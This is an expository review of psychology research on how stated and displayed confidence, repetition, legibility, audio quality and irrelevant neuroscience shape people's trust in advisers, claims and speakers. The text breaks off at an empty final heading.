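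In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) examined why overconfident people can escape a penalty. In their first experiment, 444 people recruited online chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a test of guessing emotions from faces. The pair's average score determined the chance of a prize. Half of the participants read what the candidates had said about a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one expected to have scored below average.

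The other half watched 30-second videos in which the candidates talked about themselves without mentioning the practice round. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs, looked up at the interviewer and spoke in a sure voice. The cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round, and then chose again.

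Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harder task, with women as the candidates, and with students who met the candidates in person or read their statements. The students learned that both candidates had scored about average. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

| Experiment | Stated confidence, before and after | Confident manner, before and after |
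|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Harder task | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Women as candidates | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Meeting in person | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

When the scores came out, candidates who had stated their confidence lost their advantage, while those who had only shown confidence in their manner kept theirs. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A loud voice does not commit the speaker to being 70% or 95% sure, or even show what the speaker is sure about. In a further experiment, both candidates responded to their poor scores by claiming that they had never been confident. On a six-point scale, participants rated the believability of the confident candidate's denial at 3.63 on average if he had only acted confidently and 2.33 if he had stated his confidence.

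A simpler explanation for the first result is that the candidates in the videos talked about things like where they grew up, so perhaps they had made no claim about the test that could turn out to be false. Tenney and colleagues tested this in an experiment where all participants watched the same silent behaviour. A confident man nodded and moved his finger fluently over a tablet, while a cautious one hesitated. Some participants believed the men were taking the practice test, and others believed they were rating products online. After learning that both men had scored below average on the test, 47% of the first group and 63% of the second chose the confident man. People do hold confidence against someone when they know exactly what he was confident about.

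The last experiment extended this to advisers. Students playing managers watched five-second clips in which two advisers each announced two business decisions, and later learned that each adviser had been right once and wrong once. Of the students who heard the clips, 38% said they would believe the confident adviser over the cautious one about a further decision, compared with 57% of those who watched without sound. The students without sound still inferred that the confident adviser was surer of his decisions, but they did not penalise him for it.

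The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study stated exact percentages alongside a forecast that participants could check, which made overconfidence unusually easy to punish. An adviser who wants the benefits of confidence without the accountability can therefore speak firmly and avoid giving a number.

### What people miss even when they see the results

Penalising an overconfident adviser is a crude correction. A listener who knows that an adviser's confidence is typically 15 percentage points too high could subtract 15 points from it and keep using the advice. Stanciu and Fiser give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on their last maths test. One had expected 100% and the other 60%. If the first is now 90% sure of solving a problem and the second is 70% sure, their real chances are probably nearer to 60% and 80%, so the less confident classmate is the better one to ask.

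Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people make this correction. Their 60 participants watched two fictional advisers bet 120 times on which of two pictures showed a particular alien, and saw the right answer each time. Every 30 rounds, the participants also saw each adviser's average confidence and number of correct answers. They then placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures, relying only on the two advisers, who always disagreed.

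Some participants had a well-calibrated adviser and an equally accurate one who overstated their confidence. They should have followed the overconfident adviser only when that adviser's stated confidence was more than 15 points higher than the other's. On average, they followed whichever adviser stated more confidence, although individuals varied widely. Other participants had an adviser who understated their confidence, and they also failed to correct for it. When two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants favoured the accurate one by about the right amount, so they were not simply inattentive. They had learned how often each adviser was right but did not adjust for how much each one exaggerated. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, and no adviser had a motive to exaggerate. Such a motive might have made participants more suspicious.

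Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured such errors against the best use that anyone could have made of the advice. In two experiments, 89 participants judged the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and stated their confidence. They then saw the judgment and confidence of an artificial adviser, revised their own judgment and learned the right answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each:

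- two advisers who were 20 percentage points more or less accurate than the participant
- two who were 20 points more or less confident on average, but equally accurate
- two whose confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones either very well or not at all
- one who matched the participant on all three measures

For comparison, Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian model that started with no assumptions about the adviser and updated its estimates after every answer. In each round, the model used the information available to the participant to calculate the final judgment most likely to be right. The distance between this judgment and the participant's own measured how much better the participant could have used the advice.

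In the first experiment, advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, but participants gave too much weight to advisers who were more confident overall. According to the regression estimates, a 20-point lead in either average confidence or accuracy raised the weight of advice by about 0.06. In the model, the increases were about 0.03 for confidence and 0.17 for accuracy, so participants responded to average confidence about twice as strongly as they should have, and to accuracy about a third as strongly.

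Participants made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one round to the next, although these changes can show which answers to accept. Most of the shortfall came from this neglect, since participants used their own confidence almost as much as the model did. They also had trouble learning whose confidence was informative, and after 54 rounds with each adviser they did not reliably distinguish the one with excellent resolution from the one with none.

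In this task, people lost more accuracy by giving too little weight to good advisers than by trusting overconfident ones. The advisers were as accurate as the participants on average, so a weight of advice of about 0.5 would have been appropriate, but participants favoured their own views and the actual average was 0.36. It stayed below 0.5 even for the adviser who was 20 points more accurate. Participants' final accuracy was 12 points below the model's with that adviser but only 3 points below with the overconfident one, and the 3-point gap could be due to chance.

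Participants were overconfident themselves. In the first experiment, they were 69% confident on average and right 46% of the time, despite learning the answer after every round. Those who were more overconfident made worse use of advice. A person who overestimates their own accuracy sees less reason to listen to an adviser, even a well-calibrated one.

In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants before each block of rounds how they and the adviser scored on accuracy, average confidence and resolution. Participants could now tell the advisers apart on all three measures, but their overall use of advice came no closer to the model's. They still gave advice an average weight of 0.35 and relied too much on average confidence. Knowing that an adviser is overconfident is evidently not enough to make people correct for it.

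### Why advisers keep overstating

Customers who reward confidence and barely penalise mistakes give advisers a reason to exaggerate. Radzevick and Moore argued in 2011 that such customers are "getting what they paid for". If so, advisers should become more modest when customers start to punish overconfidence.

Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this hypothesis with 216 people recruited online. They made ten stock predictions and rated their confidence in each from 50% to 100%. Half did this privately. The others were advisers, and each had a partner who saw their confidence and then decided whether to pay for the prediction. Advisers earned a ticket in a prize draw each time their partner paid.

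The partner was in fact an algorithm, which Van Zant based on the choices of 101 real clients and adjusted so that overconfidence gave advisers no overall advantage. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised an adviser's odds of being hired by 5%, so an adviser who claimed 90% instead of 70% had about 2.65 times the odds (1.05²⁰). In later rounds, each extra point lowered the odds by 5% after a wrong prediction and had no effect after a correct one.

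Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time. Advisers were more overconfident than people who predicted privately, and still were in the tenth round. People who predicted privately became less overconfident after a mistake and advisers did not, though this difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. The partner's choices varied at random, as real clients' choices do, which made the penalty for overconfidence hard to notice. Advisers were more overconfident than private predictors unless overconfidence was fairly strongly linked to losing the client.

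Having a client accounted for only a small part of the advisers' overconfidence. Their confidence averaged 82%, and having a client added a few points to the 28-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Most people in the experiment overestimated the accuracy of their predictions even without a client.

In Van Zant's other studies, the advisers' additional overconfidence was deliberate. They inflated their confidence when they knew others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their own interests, not because they had deceived themselves or sincerely wanted to help. Van Zant interprets this as a habit of self-promotion that advisers keep up even when it stops working.

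Sounding confident makes more sense for advisers who rarely see the same client twice. With each new client, confidence raises their chance of being hired, and no past mistake counts against them. A heart surgeon meeting a new bypass patient is in much the same position, unless the patient looks up the surgeon's past results.

### Whether accuracy is cheap to see

Overconfidence is most likely to backfire when listeners can easily compare a definite claim with its outcome. Sah and colleagues give weather forecasters and sports tipsters as examples, because their predictions are specific and the results soon become public. They contrast these with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, depend on many conditions and take a long time to come true or fail. On matters of opinion, there may be no agreed answer to show that a confident person was wrong.

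Tenney and colleagues point out that a person caught in a confident error can attack the credibility of whoever reports it, for example by calling the evidence inaccurate. Listeners who believe this no longer have clear evidence that the speaker was wrong.

Accuracy is hard to judge when outcomes depend partly on chance, because even good advisers are sometimes wrong and bad ones can be right by luck. Sah and colleagues therefore recommend judging advisers by whether their confidence fits their record rather than by single results. An adviser who claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will make about three mistakes in ten predictions, while a well-calibrated adviser with the same confidence would make about one. But the overconfident adviser still has about a 15% chance of making no more than one mistake in ten, so a client who sees only a few predictions may have no reason to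 doubt the 90%.

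## Does a statement that is easier to process seem more true?

People can respond to how easy a message feels to process, as well as to the adviser's confidence. This feeling of ease, called processing fluency, can arise because the print is clear, the meaning comes quickly or the reader has met the claim before. If people treat fluency as a sign of truth, clear print or repetition could lead them to believe a claim that has nothing else in its favour.

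### How ease could turn into belief

The usual explanation has four steps. Suppose a reader comes across the claim that the ice cream cone dates from 1924.

1. The reader takes the sentence in quickly, perhaps because they read the same sentence last week.
2. They feel this ease, usually without giving it much thought.
3. They misread its source. People notice their feelings more readily than the causes of those feelings, so the reader connects the ease with the claim and not with last week's reading.
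4. They use the feeling as evidence, and the claim seems true.

A reader who recognised the real cause at the third step could discount the feeling.

Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several features that affect how easily people perceive a message, such as the contrast between print and background, the readability of handwriting and the clarity of a recording. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, distinguish this *perceptual fluency* from *conceptual fluency*, the ease of grasping what a message means. The word "boat", for example, is easier to grasp after "the stormy seas tossed the" than on its own, even in the same print.

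Repeating a statement can make its words easier to read and its meaning easier to understand, because the reader has already processed both. An experiment that repeats statements word for word therefore can't show which kind of ease affected the reader, or whether ease was responsible at all.

### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) ran the first well-known experiment on repetition and truth. Their participants rated the truth of trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Later sessions mixed repeated statements with new ones. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

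Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Most later experiments take place in a single session. Participants first read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of each statement in a longer list that includes both old and new ones. Researchers usually choose statements that few participants could know to be true or false.

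A 2010 meta-analysis of studies published up to 2006 estimated the effect of repetition on perceived truth at about d = 0.49. The effect was 0.53 when researchers compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) updated this estimate with 366 effects from 182 studies and 31,184 participants. The simple average rose to g = 0.57 (*Supplementary Information*), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. This average is probably too high. An earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, which suggests that some researchers did not publish nonsignificant results.

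Small studies are the most likely to distort an average in this way. Their estimates vary a lot by chance, and a small study usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has pushed its estimate upwards. If those that miss significance stay unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than big ones. Ye and colleagues found this pattern and used it to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would show. The corrected effect was 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44.

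If ratings follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen person's average rating of repeated statements will be higher than another person's average rating of new ones about 66% of the time. With an effect of 0.37 it will be higher about 60% of the time, and with no effect, 50% of the time.

The correction is uncertain because many of the original papers left out figures needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues filled in plausible values, and the corrected effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they chose. Only 43 of the 182 studies had a low risk of bias, mainly because few researchers had registered their plans in advance, but the effects in those 43 did not differ significantly from those in the other studies.

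### What changes the effect of repetition

The studies' results also differed by much more than chance would explain. The table shows some of the comparisons Ye and colleagues made to find out why. The effect sizes in the table are simple averages for each group. When Ye and colleagues tested each difference, they held the other features of the studies constant.

| Comparison | Effect sizes (g) | Clear difference? |
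|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements / news headlines | 0.41 / 0.17 | Yes |
| No sign of whether the statement is true / a sign that it is false | 0.43 / −0.18 | Yes |
| First shown for over 5 seconds / for 5 seconds or less | 0.48 / 0.39 | Only under some assumptions |
| Repeated in the same words / in different words | 0.36 / 0.63 | No |
| Read / heard | 0.38 / 0.30 | No |
| True statements / false statements | 0.46 / 0.33 | No |

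Repetition lowered belief if participants had some indication that a statement was false when they first encountered it, such as a correction or an unreliable source. On average, they later rated these statements as less true than new ones. Repetition raises belief much less when people are asked to judge a statement's truth the first time they read it.

Headlines may produce a smaller effect because researchers did not select them for being hard to judge. Readers may also be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. Together, differences like these accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies.

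The effect seems to extend beyond careless or less able people. Ye and colleagues cite studies that found it in participants aged 5 to 80, across different levels of cognitive ability, and even when researchers paid participants for accurate answers. However, nearly all the research comes from Europe and North America.

### Statements in colours that are easy to read

If repeated statements seem more true because they are easier to process, other ways of making a statement easier to process should have the same effect. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested this by changing only how easy statements were to read. The statements all had the same form, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and appeared in different colours on a white screen.

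Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements, half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Some were printed in blue or red, which stood out clearly against the background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance.

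Nobody had seen the statements before, so repetition could not explain the difference. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. But the effect of colour was tiny, at d = 0.13, compared with about 0.49 for repetition in the 2010 meta-analysis. By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen rating of an easy-to-read statement would be higher than one of a hard-to-read statement only about 54% of the time.

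Later studies of legibility gave mixed results. Parks and Toth (2006) varied the print and found no overall effect on rated truth, only a small effect (d = 0.12) that depended on other features of the experiment. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found a larger effect (d = 0.51). They tested the idea that ease matters most when it is unexpected, for example when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Readers who have seen only clear print have no reason to notice that it is clear.

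Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested this idea in two online studies. They varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast, and in one condition participants first calibrated the colours on their own screens. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours made reading easier. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true the statements seemed. After pooling their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

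This result is a problem for the claim that anything that makes a statement easier to process also makes it seem truer. If participants read a statement faster and still don't find it truer, faster reading is not enough to produce belief. The result doesn't count against the effect of repetition, which has much more evidence behind it, but it makes it less likely that repetition works simply by making words easier to see.

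### Ease of meaning

Vogel and colleagues compared legibility and meaning in the same experiment. They repeated statements in different words, so that the second version was easier to understand without looking the same. Participants might first read that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag, and later see "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Half the statements in the later list were in high contrast and half in low contrast.

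The first experiment had 264 participants. About half rated how true the statements were, and the rest rated how pretty they looked, both on six-point scales. In the second experiment, 102 participants made both kinds of judgment. They saw each statement for five seconds before learning which question to answer, so they could not decide in advance to ignore the wording or the colours. The table shows how many points each kind of ease added to the average rating.

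| | Repeated meaning | High contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Beauty, first experiment | No clear effect | 1.00 |
| Beauty, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Contrast strongly affected judgements of beauty, so the choice of colours alone does not explain its weak effect on judgements of truth. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish between different kinds of ease and rely mostly on the kind that seems relevant to the question, such as visual clarity when judging how a sentence looks and ease of understanding when judging whether it is true.

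This goes against the third step of the usual explanation, at least in its simplest form. If people had no idea where their feeling of ease came from, clear print and familiar meaning would affect every judgment in the same way. Participants did separate the two, but imperfectly, since contrast still had a small effect on judgments of truth in both experiments. Vogel and colleagues suggest that legibility may matter more when readers have no better cue, as in the earlier studies that varied only legibility.

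### Is it really the feeling of ease?

Repeating a statement also leaves a memory, and people may respond to that memory without any feeling of ease. Unkelbach and Rom proposed an alternative account in 2017, in which a statement seems true when its ideas fit together with what a person already has in memory. In this account, reading the statement once links those ideas, so it fits better the next time.

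One of their experiments set this account against ease. Participants who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera later processed the statement that *Falstaff* was Verdi's last opera more quickly, since most of its content was already familiar. But they found the second statement less true than they otherwise would have, because it contradicted the first. If ease alone produced belief, the *Falstaff* statement should have gained from the earlier reading. (It happens to be the true one.)

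Vogel and colleagues reply that response times mix the ease of reading a sentence with the ease of understanding it. A reader might quickly recognise the words about Verdi and still have trouble fitting the new claim into memory. If so, what Unkelbach and Rom call a good fit could be the same thing as conceptual fluency. That would preserve the fluency explanation but make it harder to test, because reading speed would no longer be a reliable measure of how fluent a statement is.

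Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach, in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, found that people rated a statement as more true when told it had been repeated, even though they had not experienced the repetition. No earlier reading could have made the statement easier for them to process. They seem to have reasoned, perhaps sensibly, that a repeated statement is more likely to be true. Some of the effect of repetition may therefore come from people's beliefs about repetition rather than from ease of processing.

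A study of response times suggests that several processes contribute. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough to answer "true" or "false". In their first experiment, with 75 participants, repetition had three effects:

- it shortened the time spent on things other than weighing the evidence, such as reading
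- it gave people a leaning towards "true"
- it made the evidence for "true" build up faster

All three effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

In the second experiment, 81 participants read a question, which they might have seen before, and then judged whether a one-word answer was true. They read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true". But once they had seen the answer, evidence built up no faster than for new questions. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may begin gathering evidence while still reading the question.

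### Why ease can be a good cue

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people use fluency to judge truth because they have learned that fluent statements are more often true. His account builds on Brunswik's lens model, with ease of processing as the cue and truth as the hidden quality being judged.

There are reasons to expect ease of processing to be a somewhat valid cue to truth. People mostly say what they believe, and many of their beliefs about everyday matters are correct. Also, a question such as when the ice cream cone was invented has one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If six people out of ten give the right date and the other four each give a different wrong date, a listener will hear the right date six times and each wrong one once.

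Familiarity can be a useful cue to whether a statement is true. Suppose that 50 of 100 statements are true, and that a person has already met 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Of the 25 statements that feel familiar, 20 are true, so a familiar statement has a 0.8 probability of being true, compared with 0.4 for an unfamiliar one. Someone with no other knowledge of the subject would do well to believe the familiar statements.

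An experimenter breaks the link between familiarity and truth by repeating half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A familiar statement is then true with probability 0.5, so familiarity is no more useful for judging truth than a confident tone is for judging advisers who have all learned to imitate it. Participants who still rely on familiarity are using a rule that works elsewhere. A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) for the new meta-analysis made the related point that people who rely on fluency are not always misattributing it.

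The argument works less well for legible print. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but this difference disappears when they don't know whether the statements are true. Ease of reading seems to follow from belief, so it can't help someone judge a statement they have no belief about yet.

### Teaching people the opposite

If people learned to connect ease with truth, they should also be able to learn the reverse. Unkelbach tested this by having participants judge statements that were very easy to get right, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and telling them after each answer whether they were correct. Every true statement appeared in a faint colour and every false one in a clear colour. Participants then judged statements that few people would know, without feedback, and rated the faint ones as true more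 often than the clear ones.

In another experiment, Unkelbach used the same training with colours but varied repetition in the test. Participants now judged new statements as truer than repeated ones. They had apparently learned something about ease in general and applied it to the ease that comes from repetition, which had played no part in the training.

Silva and colleagues (2016) found two limits to this result. In their first experiment, with 45 students, one group had the training with colours and another had a version with repetition, in which all the false statements were ones they had already read and all the true ones were new. Both groups gave the right answers during training. Afterwards, the colour group rated faint statements as truer, as in Unkelbach's study, but the repetition group still rated repeated statements as truer.

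In the second experiment, 53 students received the training with colours and then took a test that varied both colour and repetition. Students who had learned that clear print meant "false" applied this to the colours but not to repetition. They favoured repeated statements even more than students with the opposite training did. The lesson about colours may have carried over to repetition in Unkelbach's study only because participants had no colours to apply it to.

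Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot undo a link between repetition and truth that a lifetime of experience has reinforced. Experience may never have reinforced the link between legibility and truth in this way. People might judge clear print to be truer merely because it feels familiar, which would explain why its effect is weaker and easier to reverse. The experiments were small, but the explanation also fits the large body of evidence on repetition and the inconsistent results on contrast.

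How people interpret repetition can also depend on the question they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true. People may have learned that false stories also circulate widely, and they may think of this when asked about fake news. Repetition could not have both effects if people always took ease of processing as a sign of truth.

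### Does knowing better protect people?

Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating a statement raised belief in it even when participants could be expected to know the answer. People who know the right answer can apparently still find a wrong one more convincing after reading it twice. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could sway only people who did not know the answer.

That study measured what people knew after they had read the statements, so the reading could have affected their answers. *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods* (Fazio, 2020) tested people's knowledge first. Repetition still increased belief in statements that contradicted what they knew.

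Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach a judgment. In one, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease can settle the matter before they consult their memory at all. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

where K is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G is the chance that a guess comes out as "true".

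If repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3 and guesses are evenly split (G = 0.5), the models predict these shares of "true" answers, first for a new false statement and then for a repeated one.

| | Knowledge first | Ease first |
|---|---|---|
| Person has no relevant knowledge (K = 0) | 55% → 65% | 55% → 65% |
| Person usually knows better (K = 0.9) | 5.5% → 6.5% | 14.5% → 33.5% |

In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Heck and Schmidt use the same two models to examine how repetition harms judgment. If people rely on their knowledge first, repetition only changes the answers they give when they don't know. If they rely on ease of processing first, repetition also makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

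In 2015 the ease-first model fitted the data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identified two problems with that comparison. The knowledge-first model had more unknown quantities than the data could determine, because ease and guessing led to the same answers. It also assumed that people retrieve knowledge as easily for false statements as for true ones, although reading that desert animals sleep by night should make it harder to remember that they often sleep by day. When the researchers fixed both problems and fitted the models to seven existing sets of data, including those from 2015, neither model was clearly better.

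They then ran an experiment in which the models' predictions would differ more. The 198 participants judged true statements, plausible false ones and highly implausible false ones. People rarely call the highly implausible statements true, so repetition had plenty of room to raise their ratings, but it raised them less (d = 0.17) than those of plausible false statements (0.25) or true ones (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not.

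The researchers' second experiment is less decisive. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint that was either helpful or unrelated to the topic. A student judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine might first read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate. They should also have reduced the effect of repetition if knowledge came first, but they did not. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, but its predictions still differed from the data by more than chance would explain.

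Fazio's studies and the small increase for implausible statements both indicate that repetition can raise belief even in statements people know enough to reject. But knowledge limits the effect when a statement is blatantly false. The 2015 result does not show that ease generally overrides knowledge, because its data fit the opposite account about equally well once that account has a workable model.

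### A judge who knows nothing about the subject

Both models make the same prediction for someone with no relevant knowledge (K = 0), whose answers all come from ease of processing or from guessing. A patient listening to two surgeons disagree about a technique is nearly in this position, while a third surgeon could reject at least the worst of the false claims.

However, complete ignorance may also offer some protection. Arkes, Hackett and Boehm found in 1989 that repetition had no effect on how true statements seemed when they came from fields participants said they knew little about. This would make sense if a claim has to connect with something in memory before repetition can make it seem true. A sentence full of unfamiliar surgical terms may be no more meaningful on the second reading. The people most open to the effect may then be those who, like most clients after a few hours of reading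 about their problem, know enough to follow a claim but not enough to check it.

For such a person, repetition is a bigger risk than clear print. A well-designed leaflet probably makes its claims only slightly more believable, if at all, although it may change what readers think of its author. The effect of repetition is modest but much better established, and it can occur even when the repeated claims add no evidence, as when the disciples of Goldman's guru agree with him. If five websites copy one surgeon's press release, its claims are still easier to take in on the fifth site than on the first.

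## Does polished delivery make a speaker or an explanation seem more expert?

People who can't judge what a speaker says still form an opinion of the speaker. If that opinion depends partly on how easy the speech is to process, a bad microphone could make an expert seem less competent. But many writers try to look expert by filling their work with equations, technical terms and long words, which make it harder to read. In most experiments, poor sound lowers listeners' opinion of a speaker, while difficult writing impresses some readers and puts others off.

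### Scientists and witnesses in poor sound

Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), played people recordings of scientists with good or poor sound. Gersema (2018) describes the two experiments in *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear*. In the first, 97 people watched short clips of two conference talks, one about engineering and one about physics, with poor sound in one of them. Viewers thought the talk with poor sound was worse, the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. In the second, 99 other people heard radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist, and poor sound again lowered their opinion of both the scientist and the research.

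The words were the same in both versions, and scientists rarely control how a conference or radio station records them. Sound quality is therefore almost useless for judging a scientist's competence.

In *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) tested whether poor sound also makes witnesses seem less credible, using 593 participants across three experiments. In the first, 195 people heard recordings of two boys, aged 10 and 11, describing a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor. The researchers added an echo to one recording and cleaned up the other. Participants rated the boy whose recording had the echo as less credible, reliable and trustworthy (d = 0.32).

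Participants also found the witness much harder to understand when the testimony had an echo, and in the second experiment they remembered key facts less well (d = 0.44). Someone who has missed part of a witness's account has good reason to rely on it less, so the lower ratings were not necessarily a mistake.

To address this problem, the researchers had participants in the third experiment read a summary of a trial, estimate the defendant's guilt, hear an adult witness and then estimate it again. Poor sound made the witness seem less credible (d = 0.55). It also reduced the testimony's effect on estimates of guilt, even when the researchers held memory for the key facts constant.

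Bild and colleagues relate these results to research on names and accents. People trust speakers less if their names are hard to pronounce, even when all the names come from the same part of the world. People also find eyewitnesses with foreign accents less credible, but prejudice could explain that, rather than difficulty in listening. An echo isn't associated with any group of people, so it is a cleaner test of whether ease of listening matters.

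### Tinny voices

Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) made recordings sound tinny, as a cheap microphone does on a video call, but kept the words easy to make out. According to their abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*, speakers seemed less intelligent, hireable, credible and romantically desirable when their voices sounded tinny. This held for male and female voices, different accents and even clearly computer-generated voices.

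More than 5,100 people took part, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. In the recordings, the speaker applied for a job, introduced themselves as a potential romantic partner or described a car accident. Each listener heard only one recording, as Scholl explains in WBHM's *Speaking into a microphone?*, so nobody could compare a tinny version with a clear one. To check that listeners had understood the words, the researchers asked some of them to transcribe the recording after rating the speaker.

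In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, Barnstone (2025) repeated the job-application part of the study and found no clear effect. The table compares these results with those for witnesses.

| Speaker | Judgment | Advantage of clear sound (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Child witness | Credibility | 0.32 |
| Adult witness | Credibility | 0.55 |
| Job applicant, human voice | Hireability | 0.35 |
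| Job applicant, computer voice | Hireability | 0.43 |
| Job applicant, computer voice | Intelligence | 0.20 |
| Replication, both voices | Hireability | 0.14 |
| Replication, both voices | Intelligence | 0.07 |

Microphone quality had a larger effect on whether listeners would hire the applicant (an effect size of 0.43) than on how intelligent he seemed (0.20). A listener to the clear recording would rate him higher than a listener to the tinny one about 62% of the time on hiring and about 56% of the time on intelligence.

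The replication analysed answers from 217 people, far fewer than the 600 or 1,200 in each of the original experiments on job applications. Its margin of error for the effect on hireability runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, which includes the original result for the human voice. People who heard the tinny version said they understood slightly less of it, which should, if anything, have increased the effect. Barnstone suggests that people may have become used to bad microphones since the original researchers planned their experiments in 2021. The type of voice mattered much more than the microphone. The human voice received an average hireability rating of 74 out of 100, and the computer voice received 59.

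Other studies of job interviews did find an effect. In two experiments in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people rated candidates in simulated Skype interviews as less hireable when the recording was poor. The researchers degraded both the picture and the sound, so the result does not show the effect of either alone. Kaczmarek and Kelley (2025) report in a conference poster, *Sounds Two Good*, that poor sound affected hiring decisions and starting salary offers.

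An employer may have some reason to hold a bad microphone against a candidate, who could have tested it before the interview. That reasoning doesn't apply to a scientist recorded by someone else, or to a child giving evidence. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved in the tinny-voice study, told Scientific American that real hiring decisions have higher stakes and involve many more factors. Real applicants also tend to answer spontaneously instead of reading a statement aloud.

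### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail can take effort to read, but it can also look like a sign of knowledge. Suppose a psychologist finds that people remember the beginning of a list better than the middle. Saying that the middle is harder to remember would be a circular explanation. Adding that brain scans show activity in areas involved in memory would not improve it, because the finding was already about memory.

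In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether superfluous neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes their design. Participants read about psychological phenomena and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, and bad ones only restated it. Each kind appeared with or without the neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it put what readers already knew into other terms.

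The first experiment had 81 participants with no training in neuroscience. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, and the difference was largest for bad explanations. Neuroscience experts rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience as no more satisfying than those without it, and in some cases as less satisfying.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes later studies by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which participants chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, but had trouble when only the bad one contained neuroscience. The researchers also found that any reference to the brain had a similar effect, even without technical terms, so readers probably weren't just impressed by difficult words.

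Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, report that attempts to replicate the persuasive effect of neuroscience, and a related effect of brain images, had largely failed. In their two experiments, participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They considered the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with what they already believed, and judged the same study harshly when it did not. Neuroscience may therefore impress people mostly when they have no reason to resist the conclusion.

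### A meaningless equation

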